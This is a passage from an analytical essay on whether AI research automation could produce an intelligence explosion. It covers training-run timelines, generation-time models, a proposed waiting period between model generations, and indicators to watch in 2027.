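Even with unlimited labour and plenty of chips, training a new model takes time, and the longest runs take three months or more. In the example without a compute limit, the fourth doubling of software efficiency takes 2.7 months. By the time a three-month training run finished, its methods would therefore be less than half as efficient as the newest ones.

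Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines the generation time as the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. In some models of an explosion, progress becomes infinitely fast at a particular date. Ord shows that this is impossible unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be very fast if the generation time is fixed. If a company builds three generations a year and each is four times as efficient as the last, efficiency rises 64-fold in a year. If the gains instead grow from 4-fold to 8-fold and then 16-fold, efficiency rises 512-fold with the same generation time.

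Forethought asked whether having to train each model from scratch would prevent an explosion. It concluded that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, because developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if better methods make training 30 times as efficient, a company can finish a run in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Faster progress also makes short runs more attractive, since a model that takes months to train may be out of date by the time it is ready. If the first run took three months and each later run took two thirds as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into nine months.

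But a training run can't become arbitrarily short if developers also want the largest possible model, and they still have to prepare the data and test the result. Forethought acknowledges that sustaining progress might use so much of the efficiency gains that too little is left to shorten runs.

Developers can avoid some of these runs by training an existing model further on new tasks, giving it better tools or letting it work on a problem for longer. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual improvements of this kind often had the same effect in a particular area as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally the same effect as an increase of about a hundredfold. These gains can arrive within days or weeks. No one knows how long they can continue without a new base model, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much slow processes such as training would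 limit an explosion.

Developers or governments could also add a delay on purpose. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This would matter more as development got faster: it would lengthen a six-month generation by a third to a half, but a one-month generation would take three to four times as long. Even if all other work were instant, there could be only four to six such generations a year. The wait would apply only to much stronger models, though, so a company could still make many smaller improvements unless the rules limited their total effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period.

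### Evidence to look for in 2027

The clearest evidence for Cotra would be progress that keeps accelerating without unusual growth in compute. Anthropic's best models gained about 13.6 points a year on its version of the capability index before the recent speed-up, which roughly doubled that pace. A gain of about 27 points in 2027 would mean that the faster pace had continued. A gain of 50 or more would be strong evidence that the acceleration was compounding, if the index still had enough difficult tasks to measure it. Naam's forecast would look much more plausible if the pace returned to about 14 points while AI took over more of the work.

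A steady pace of 27 points would be harder to interpret. If labour uplift rose from 10 to 30 during the year but progress got no faster, AI would probably be only just offsetting harder problems or a shortage of chips. If uplift stayed the same, the models might have stopped getting better at research. Outsiders could tell these cases apart only if companies published how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems.

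Comparing companies would also help. If progress accelerated only at companies whose compute for experiments had grown unusually fast, that would support Tadepalli's explanation and weaken the case for a loop that runs on software alone. If progress accelerated at a company whose research compute had barely grown, that would support Cotra's forecast.

Tests of research judgement could provide an answer sooner than the index. Anthropic's best model won only about 20% of comparisons at moments where the human researcher had already chosen a good next step. If models began to win most of these, and their choices also led to better full-sized models, Naam's and Lambert's objections would be much weaker. Further gains on code-speed tests would matter much less, because all sides already expect agents to do well on them.

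Some impressive achievements wouldn't distinguish the forecasts. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance, and Erdil about 20%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Such a robot would therefore fit his slower forecast as well as Kokotajlo's.

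If the leading companies adopted Amodei's waiting period and progress then slowed during the year, that would be only weak evidence for Naam, because Cotra's extrapolation assumes that nobody pauses.
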